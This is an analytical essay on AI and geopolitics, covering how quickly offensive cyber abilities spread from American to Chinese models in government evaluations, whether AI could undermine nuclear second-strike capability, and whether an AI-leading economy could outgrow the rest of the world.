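Cyber attacks are the best test of how fast a dangerous ability spreads, because AISI has tested American and Chinese models on the same exercise. The exercise, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise. Anthropic gave access to the model only to selected organizations for defensive work.

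Mythos Preview soon had a close rival. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that same month, finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. It also solved 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's restrictions had prevented ordinary customers from distilling its model, but they could not stop a company with comparable resources from building a similar one.

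In May Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on some important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites the release as evidence of how quickly an American lead can shrink. A week after Kimi K3 came out, CAISI (2026) published a joint British and American evaluation with a much less alarming result.

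| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Attacks on a browser component that gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, three months after the first American model did so. Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, but if each had an independent one-in-ten chance, an attacker would need about a dozen attempts to match the odds of one attempt with the best American model. Many attackers could afford that, though in a real network the failures might alert defenders, whom the simulation leaves out.

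The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, which limit the answers a copy can learn from. The evaluators had switched these safeguards off to measure what the American models could do.

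By October, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed leaders, at the short end of Amodei's estimate. A model that far behind can still do harm. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 used those fixes to work out how to attack six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Finding an unknown flaw is much harder, so a leader's advantage should be greatest there.

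Defenders can use the lag to find and repair weaknesses with the strongest closed models before criminals get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI's figures put the lag at four to seven months, and it may grow a little if Chinese companies limit what they release. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive skills of recent models and that Alibaba released its newest flagship without weights. China's Commerce Ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If this continues, tests of public models will show less of what Chinese companies can do in private.

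### Whether copying will stay this easy

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, argues that American strategy depends on three uncertainties: how easily AI advances can be copied, how far AI will progress, and whether China is really racing to the frontier. Secrecy and export controls could protect a lasting lead if copying becomes hard, but they gain a country only a few months at a time if it stays easy.

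Abiri is confident that AI will stay easy to copy because it is software and spreads quickly. On this view, a government that gives up safety rules to get ahead trades lasting protection for a brief advantage. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, wants the United States to compete harder with China but thinks a lasting lead is unlikely, because Chinese companies are only months behind and spend a fraction as much. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, similarly argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that neither country can achieve true dominance in the technology.

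Abiri's claim that leads evaporate in months is true of particular models but not of the overall ranking. Rivals have usually reproduced a new ability within a year, so a leader would have to act quickly to gain anything permanent from it. But the United States has stayed ahead since 2023, because by the time Chinese companies match one American model, American companies have released a better one.

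Catching up may also get harder. If each new generation of models needs a data centre costing tens of billions of dollars, a follower could know how to match the leader but be unable to afford it. Companies can already refuse to sell access to their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which prevents rivals from distilling them. Epoch AI says the leaders' use of AI in their own research could widen the gap even if the difference in chips stayed the same. Segal argues that if models keep needing huge resources and AI also becomes able to improve itself rapidly, middle powers such as Japan and the European Union will never catch up, but he leaves open whether either will happen.

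If AI did most of the research, fewer employees would know a company's methods, so rivals would have fewer people to hire away for that knowledge. However, the AI model's weights would contain much of the company's research ability, so a thief who copied them would get its AI researchers as well as its product. A thief with a tenth of the company's chips could run only about a tenth as many of these researchers. Export controls on chips and the security of the leader's servers would therefore both matter more than they do now.

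## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

A leader that did decades of military research in a few years would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. Russia and China can destroy American cities, and the United States can destroy theirs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that losing the race to AGI would be much less frightening if the winner could not dominate the losers, who might then have time to catch up. Nuclear retaliation is therefore the hardest test of the second condition, that the leader can turn its lead into power.

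### Second-strike capability

A country has **second-strike capability** if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that starting a nuclear war is suicidal while both sides have this capability. She and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote in *Foreign Affairs* about whether AI could take it away, and they think it probably won't.

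Countries protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States has bombers, as well as missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which Winter-Levy says Americans would not accept on their roads.

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this was more revolutionary than the size of the explosions. The political scientist James Fearon applies the idea to AI in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND volume. He compares intense conflict between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side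 bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can then beat a stronger one.

North Korea is his main example. It has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Winter-Levy makes a similar point about Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's at market exchange rates, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters Russian leaders consider vital. Some theorists think a larger or more advanced arsenal gives a country leverage even over a rival that can retaliate, a claim the Stimson Center disputes.

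Deterrence protects only what a country would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep. An AI leader could still win trade disputes, arm its allies and prevail in crises that matter less to its rival. So if the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, the lead could bring primacy but not a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

### Why a nearly perfect strike is not enough

Suppose a rival has 12 missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 12 is 0.95 to the power of 12, which is only 54 per cent.

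| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all 12 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.12 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine is probably enough to make victory meaningless. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, the attacker would run an 11 per cent risk of losing many of its cities.

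The result also depends heavily on the number of targets. Most countries keep only some of their submarines at sea in peacetime, and Britain normally has one. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target, it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying two submarines. If the rival has gone on alert, with 12 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers scattered around the countryside, the chance of destroying all 112 is 0.3 per cent. Raising the chance for each target to 99 per cent brings that to 32 per cent. This is why Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind.

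These figures assume that each submarine's fate is independent of the others', which is unrealistic. Submarines of the same class have similar engines and hulls, so a method that finds one may find them all. In the extreme case, a method has a 95 per cent chance of working against every submarine and a 5 per cent chance of working against none. Each submarine still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 12 rises from 54 to 95 per cent. In a milder case, the method has a 90 per cent chance of working well, which gives it a 99 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, and a 10 per cent chance of working badly, which gives it a 59 per cent chance. Each submarine's overall chance of being destroyed is again 95 per cent, and the chance of destroying all 12 is 80 per cent.

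Shared weaknesses thus make complete success more likely, but they also make failure worse, in the extreme case leaving all 12 submarines able to fire. Countries limit the danger by keeping several kinds of weapon, because a method that finds submarines will not find a truck in a tunnel. The attacker has shared weaknesses too, since one software fault could affect all its missiles. Timing also matters, because sinking one submarine an hour early would warn the others.

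Fearon argues that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that no one can rehearse on the real target, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. Lalwani asks her audience to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A president who ordered a strike on that basis would be risking American cities on an untested claim.

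### Counterforce before AI

Long before modern AI, scholars argued about whether **counterforce**, an attack on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities, could succeed. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned that the United States might soon be able to destroy Russia's whole nuclear arsenal in a first strike. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, they have since renewed the warning and added that conventional wars increase the danger of nuclear threats.

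Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that accurate missiles had made hardened silos much less safe. Accuracy also allows smaller warheads, which produce less fallout. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) draws on this work to suggest that a future strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order one. That figure is speculative, but the point about silos matters for any argument about AI because, if weapons in known places are already vulnerable, deterrence depends mostly on weapons the attacker cannot find and on launching the others before they are hit.

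After the 2006 warning, Russia replaced much of its ageing missile force, and China went from roughly 200 warheads to more than 600 and built hundreds of new silos. China's build-up supports Fearon's expectation that a threatened country will restore its ability to retaliate. But it took most of two decades, and a country leading in AI might not give its rivals that long.

### The routes that people propose

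Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence would probably let a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces without serious casualties of its own. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang also think superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible. They expect rivals to sabotage AI projects to prevent this. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say Aschenbrenner could be right but are unsure, because nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant to AI.

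In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes comparing such claims by asking how plausible each route is, how mature its technology is, who could use it, what materials it needs, how long the leader would need, and how others could counter it. He also requires that the leader could plausibly bring itself to use the advantage, which Bostrom's definition does not. The table applies some of these questions to the four main routes.

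| Route | What works today | Who could try it | What the leader must build | Time to build at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and mobile launchers | Tracking noisy submarines in some waters, and watching known bases | United States, China | Satellites and underwater drones in large numbers | 2 to 5 years after gaining a large AI lead, on Pimpale's estimate |
| Missile defence | Stopping a few long-range missiles | United States, China | Tens of thousands of interceptors | The same 2 to 5 years |
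| Cyberattack on command and control | Breaking into ordinary networks | Many countries | Little beyond AI and access to the target | Unknown, and mostly spent gaining access |
| New weapons | None known that would disarm a major power | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Pimpale estimates two to five years for the whole system needed for a disarming strike, assuming AI in the mid-2030s that is far better than today's.

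### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. The submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies listen for them. Modern missile submarines are very quiet compared with the ocean around them, which is getting louder as shipping increases. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without having detected each other.

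Winter-Levy describes how AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that look for a submarine's wake. Pimpale would add large numbers of underwater drones to follow each submarine once a satellite had spotted it. But drones have limited endurance and trouble communicating underwater, and many of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could remove or jam them.

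The rival could also deceive the sensors by playing recordings of its submarines from decoys. It might keep the real ones close to home, where its own navy can protect them. Fearon cites a suggestion that the United States and Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote a book on AI and nuclear warfare, thinks AI would make deception easier, acting as a "fog of war machine". He also argues that combining so much uncertain data may be beyond any computer, though deterrence doesn't require that to be true.

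During parts of the Cold War, the United States could track Soviet submarines well. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union responded by building quieter submarines and keeping many of them in protected northern waters, from which newer missiles could reach the United States. A breakthrough in detection could therefore make submarines vulnerable for a time, but the United States did not attack when Soviet submarines were vulnerable, and the Soviet Union could still have retaliated with land-based missiles. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

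A new method for detecting submarines is easier to test than a whole attack, because a navy can try it on its own submarines. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists identifying undersea vehicles among the problems where AI could try thousands of ideas and check them with few resources. Tests on a navy's own submarines would still leave doubt about whether the method would find a rival's, which make different sounds and operate in different waters.

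Mobile launchers are easier to destroy, but crews can hide them in tunnels or under bridges and netting, and move them often. During the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show the value of a technological lead, coalition aircraft made more than a thousand strikes against Iraq's mobile missiles and the places that supported them. A US Air Force survey later found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed a single launcher, and some of the apparent hits may have been decoys or ordinary trucks. Satellites and image analysis have improved greatly since then. The more serious weakness is that Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrison, where an attacker already knows to look. With any warning, they can reduce that risk within days by sending the launchers out.

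AI may weaken nuclear deterrence before any country can sink a whole fleet of missile submarines. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find these submarines reliably while they are submerged could erode a country's confidence that it can retaliate.

### Missile defence

A defence that could shoot down nearly every incoming warhead would greatly help a country whose first strike missed some weapons, but it would still leave that country far from certain of escaping retaliation. Suppose each surviving submarine fires 100 warheads, and the defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all 100 warheads from one submarine is 37 per cent. If the attacker also had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines before it fired, the defence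 would raise the chance that no warhead lands from 54 to 68 per cent.

Existing defences are far weaker. The United States has 44 interceptors to protect its own territory from long-range missiles, and Pimpale estimates that each has a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, but 44 interceptors would then be enough for only 11 warheads.

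Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when defenders stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 weapons, but more than half of those were slow drones. When Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles that October, several dozen got through. Israel could withstand those hits because the warheads were not nuclear. Long-range missiles are also faster than the ones Iran fired, and can release decoys in space that are hard to tell from warheads.

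Cost has been the main obstacle to missile defence. Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses on cost, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. In the 1980s the United States considered a much smaller version called Brilliant Pebbles, but later abandoned it, partly because of the cost. The new US Golden Dome programme revives the idea.

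A defence in orbit would take years to launch, and rivals could watch it being built. At any moment, most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth. Rivals could build more missiles or choose weapons that avoid the defence. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect missile defence would look for ways to deliver a bomb without a missile, and that even a very capable AI could hardly guarantee catching every attempt.

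### Cyberattack on command and control

An attacker might cut the networks that carry the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani for 80,000 Hours, lists this among the ways some theorists think AI could end deterrence. This needs no new factories, and AI's ability to break into computers is improving quickly. But the AI models that completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack did so on a simulation of an ordinary company network, and nuclear command systems are largely cut off from the internet.

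Fearon thinks countries could separate these systems even more strictly and give commanders codes on paper. Some communication, especially to submarines, must still go by radio, which leaves a possible weakness. He also concedes that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear arsenal, although he doubts nuclear weapons would then be the most urgent problem.

Silencing headquarters may not prevent retaliation. Each British prime minister writes letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system, the "dead hand", for ordering a launch after its leaders were dead. The effects of even a successful cyberattack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before technicians restored the network. The attacker could not rehearse on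 the real network without risking discovery, and a routine software change might remove the vulnerability it planned to use.

Pimpale thinks an attacker could confuse or delay a rival's warning and launch systems for the few minutes in which leaders must decide whether to launch their silo-based missiles, though he does not expect it to hack those systems outright. Such disruption would help a first strike, but it would not stop submarines from retaliating, because they do not have to fire before the attack arrives.

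Fear of such an attack is itself dangerous. According to Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that countries that doubt their command systems might reduce the number of steps needed to launch a counterattack. Rendall and colleagues likewise think unfounded fears of a first strike could make leaders quick to launch in a crisis.

### New weapons

Superintelligence might also invent something that nobody has thought of. Aschenbrenner suggests swarms of mouse-sized drones that could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. The drones would need to travel long distances on tiny batteries, get past guards and act in large numbers at the same moment, and they could not reach a submerged submarine. He also mentions new kinds of technology that could disable all of a rival's warheads from afar, but he doesn't propose how they might work. Modern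 War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every enemy system is possible.

Fearon objects that if an AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy makes sense, because no defence would work and no government would be safe to trust with such power. He suggests starting from what AI could not do, such as predict a coin flip before the toss or the outcome of a process with far too many unknown parts. A country can use this unpredictability by choosing its submarines' routes at random. Even a brilliant weapon design depends on thousands of decisions by people who disagree, and intelligence alone does not settle those disagreements.

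There is still good reason to expect surprises. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, note that the best predictions of the shapes of the hardest proteins were about 14 per cent accurate in 1994 and 32 per cent in 2016. At that pace, predictions would not have matched laboratory measurements until the 2070s, but AlphaFold's did so in 2020. In November 2025 the group knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but warned that any country that made one would keep it secret.

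AlphaFold is not a close parallel for a disarming weapon, because it learned from a large public collection of protein structures and scientists could check its answers in a laboratory. Even if a new weapon passed every trial on a test range, its owner might still doubt that it would work against a whole arsenal at once. Pimpale expects the first dangerous inventions to be ones people can already foresee, and notes that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. If he is right, rivals would have some time to prepare.

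### Whether the leader would have enough time

Pimpale's argument depends more on producing military hardware cheaply than on brilliant inventions. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making this hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, because much of the money goes to engineers and office staff. As evidence, he cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration made up 21 to 22 per cent.

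Those figures support a smaller saving than he expects. If AI did all the research and administration for free, building and launching the rockets would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut those remaining costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that component prices also cover a lot of skilled office work. An instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Such savings would have to occur throughout the supply chain, including at firms that make metals, fuel and electronics.

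The rival's costs also have to stay high. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, much less than the two to five years that Pimpale thinks the leader would need. If the gap stayed that small, China would get cheap engineering soon after the United States and could spend the savings on more submarines, missiles and decoys. His scenario therefore works only if AI progress widens the gap first or the rival has too few chips to use what it knows. Pimpale accepts that a smaller lead makes a decisive advantage harder to gain, but he expects one country to pull away eventually.

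A defender that fell far behind might respond too slowly. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to Generous and colleagues, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They recommend preparing several different means of retaliation, so that one discovery could not defeat them all, though they admit this could start an arms race. A country can send more submarines to sea or disperse its launchers in days or weeks, as long as it has enough crews and working equipment. Having 12 submarines at sea instead of two would cut an attacker's chance of complete success from 90 to 54 per cent at the odds used earlier.

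The leader would also have to decide whether to reveal that it can destroy the rival's weapons. If it announces this, it might get its way without a war, but the rival would have a reason to build new weapons. If it hides the ability, it can gain the full advantage only by attacking. Pimpale thinks a leader with much better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce it. That is plausible for software but less so for tunnels, which a country can dig without AI.

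The leading country would also have to want to attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it had a nuclear monopoly and faced no risk of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to account for other countries' arsenals too. If China attacked the United States, NATO's mutual-defence clause would commit Britain and France to treat it as an attack on themselves, although nobody knows whether they would respond with nuclear weapons.

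The leading country might instead avoid provoking retaliation by taking many small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war to the other side. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, calls this escalation management. Fearon agrees that the first country to use AI well in battle might seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power, though he expects AI to favour defenders overall because attacking troops have to cross open ground. Deterrence is weakest against small gains of this kind, and a country with a much larger economy could afford to pursue them for years.

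## Whether one economy could outgrow all others

A country that led in AI might become dominant without threatening anyone if its economy grew so much faster than the others that it produced almost everything. Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could change economic growth, examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

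### How a larger economy could pull away

Two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If American output is eight times British output and both grow by 2 per cent a year, American output will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this because it would let a country turn output into labour. A country can already spend its output on machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers to run them. If AI systems and robots could do every kind of work, the country could buy more of them, they would produce more output, and so on. The growth rate itself would then keep rising. He illustrates this with a formula:

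Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output and t is the number of years. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table follows economies that start with outputs of 30 and 20, with k set to 0.0005.

| Year | Larger economy (yearly growth) | Smaller economy (yearly growth) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 (1.5%) | 20 (1.0%) | 1.5 |
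| 30 | 55 (2.7%) | 29 (1.4%) | 1.9 |
| 60 | 300 (15%) | 50 (2.5%) | 6 |
| 65 | 1,200 (60%) | 57 (2.9%) | 21 |

The larger economy's output would become infinite just before year 67. That is impossible, so the formula can describe only the years before some limit slows growth.

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one about 33 years later. The delay stays constant, but the gap in output widens because the larger economy grows more in each successive 33-year period. Davidson applies the same reasoning to today's growth. An economy that is 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If both economies eventually doubled every two years and the leader were still 14 years ahead, it would be seven doublings ahead and 128 times as large.

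The formula makes growth depend only on total output, which fits history badly, since Britain grew much faster in the nineteenth century than China, which had a larger economy. But Davidson is writing about a future in which machines supply the labour. Even then, the formula holds only if countries neither trade nor learn from each other, and most of his essay covers what happens when they do.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

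Countries that trade with each other grow partly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries, which produce the remaining three-quarters, could trade among themselves, and under Davidson's formula they would outgrow the United States. He concludes that a country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to leave the rest behind.

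He thinks a leader in AI might outgrow all other economies. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold while the rest of the world stood still, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of the total. On the same assumption, China would produce two-thirds. The comparison is generous to his argument, because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from about 1 per cent of the world economy. Even between 1820 and 1870, when Britain led the world in industry, its share less than doubled.

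A bloc looks more likely than a single country to outgrow all other economies. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output at market exchange rates. Their share falls below half when economists adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, because the adjustment raises those countries' share.

However, no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and replacing such a supplier would take years. Davidson considers the possibility that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He argues that a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and that its output would soon recover.

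The recovery would take about 37 years at 3 per cent growth, but only about 19 months if output doubled every year. Davidson's answer therefore works only if growth has already accelerated and the leader can sustain it without the imports it has given up. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible than a sudden one. The leader might also use the threat of separation to negotiate trade terms that preserved its lead.

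### Copying when growth is fast

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his argument is that the leading country has to discover new technology, while others can copy it. Copying is partly how Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States. To outgrow the world, the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad, even though those sales would make it richer.

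He gives the example of an American AI system that shows workers in a German factory how to build better robots. The workers, the machines and the finished robots are all in Germany. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so he expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen elsewhere, even if America has a big lead in AI. If several American companies competed to sell their systems, the German firm might keep much of the profit, and the German government could tax it.

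Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, however fast the leader is moving. If China's economy and technology progressed 100 times as fast as normal, American engineers might still need months to understand and reproduce a new Chinese product, by which time it would be obsolete. He thought that with a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked or blockaded it.

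Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up as much as invention does, because the copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo assumed that only one country had superintelligence at first, while Davidson assumed that its rivals had weaker but still powerful systems, or could buy access to the leader's. At a hundredfold speed-up, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow. Anthropic reports a speed-up of less than twofold in its own research so far.

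Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how fast factories could multiply. AI software would eventually stop improving rapidly, and followers would then get systems about as good as the leader's. Davidson thought the followers could catch up if industry still had many years of expansion ahead. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industry by the time followers had comparable AI.

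A simple calculation shows how much depends on that speed. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the world's factories and machines and a six-month head start, during which the rest of the world's stock grows at 3 per cent a year.

| Leader's stock doubles every | Leader's share after six months |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 32% |
| 3 months | 57% |
| 1 month | 95% |

Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, though he later said that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought. At his original estimate, the United States would still have far less than half of the world's industry after six months. This calculation overstates US growth, because it assumes that all the country's factories, including those that make furniture or bread, could multiply at the same pace.

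Davidson also considers a single company, for which speed is an even greater obstacle. A company that acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines would have to double that stock every month to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months. If the stock doubled every year, overtaking would take almost nine years. Davidson thinks one company outgrowing the world is plausible but unlikely, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

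The leader would also need other companies' help. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse to work with the leader on poor terms, wait six months and deal with the leader's rival instead. Kokotajlo answered that a company with superintelligence could hire away ASML's staff, buy its suppliers' output or steal its data. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because companies like ASML already protect themselves against hackers and much of their knowledge is in people's heads.

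Davidson concluded that blocking copying would take a large, coordinated effort, which the United States does not now seem able to make. He thought it might happen if a small group seized power in the leading country and used AI to control its economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. China and its partners might do the same if China led.

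A bloc might hesitate to trade only within itself for fear of setting a precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of world output, any 51 could outgrow the other 49 by trading only with each other, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would have less to fear because its government could stop a region from breaking away. The ideology argument looks weaker, since today's allies share an ideology and still argue over trade.

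### Turning an economic lead into a permanent one

Even a very large economic lead might not last, because other countries would catch up once technology reached its limits. Davidson argues that the leader could keep its lead by using its temporary advantage to take resources that nobody yet controls, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others together.

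Taking resources in space would not necessarily make a country dominant. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw what was at stake. But a country that already had 90 per cent could claim 90 per cent and keep that share after its technological lead had gone. Resources in space could therefore allow a country that had met the other three conditions to meet the fourth, which is keeping its lead for decades. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires industry in space on a scale that nobody has begun to build.

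Davidson concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying it, but he is unsure whether it would make that effort or whether the effort would work.

Sam Winter-Levy objected that growth would not bring complete domination while rivals kept their nuclear deterrent. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country with such an economic advantage would probably at some point gain enough technology to remove its rivals' second-strike capability. It would still have to destroy almost every weapon at once.

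### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

In Davidson's argument, the leader must start with more than half of world output. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma asks instead when even a modest lead would grow by itself. He defines a **decisive economic advantage** as a situation in which an initial lead in AI reinforces itself, widening the gaps in productivity and income until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time to matter. He does not claim that the leader could then coerce anyone, or that its position would last forever.

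His model has two competing blocs and tracks three gaps between them:

- x, the **technology gap**, is how much better the leader's AI is.
- z, the **deployment gap**, is how much more work the leader's AI does across its economy.
- h, the **hardware gap**, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.

Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The income gap per person, y, depends on all of them. The gaps change over time according to three equations, whose Greek letters have different meanings from those in the earlier equation for AI research:

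dx/dt = φ + λx × x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months in the simulations and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. A negative λ means the gap closes, for example because the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means better AI speeds up its own improvement, as in an intelligence explosion.

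The other letters represent the effects that link the gaps. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage holds back deployment with strength τ. The term min(z, h) means that the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

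A lead can grow even if λx is negative and the follower is steadily copying the technology. When hardware is plentiful, it grows if

β × ρ > λx × λz

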